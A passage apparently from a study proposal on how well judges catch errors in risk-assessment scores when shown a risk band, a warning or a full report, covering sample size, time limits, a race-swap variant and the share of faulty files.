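|---|---|---|---|
| Risk band | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| Risk band with a general warning | 40% | 40% | 0 points |
| Full report | 50% | 15% | 35 points |

The warning merely made judges reject more scores, both correct and incorrect, so it looks nearly as good as the full report if researchers count only the errors caught.

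The test would need more judges than earlier experiments had. Ruback and colleagues, for example, had 24 judges across all three of their versions. By the standard formula, researchers would need about 90 faulty files per display to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of errors caught from 30% to 50%. If each judge reads six faulty files, that is 15 judges per display. But decisions by the same judge tend to be similar, so the researchers would need more judges, perhaps 30 per display if the similarity is moderate.

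Half the judges in each group could have five minutes per file and the other half as long as they wanted, which would show how much of the benefit remains in a busy court. Another group could hear from a defence lawyer who had already read the report. The researchers could also give different judges the same file, changing only the defendant's race, to test whether judges catch mistakes equally often for Black and white defendants.

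The proportion of faulty files is harder to choose. If half of them contain an error, judges will soon expect one and read more carefully than they would in court. If only one in twelve does, the test is more realistic but needs six times as many files to produce the same number of errors. Researchers could first compare displays using a high proportion of faulty files, which requires fewer files overall, then retest the best display with a low proportion.
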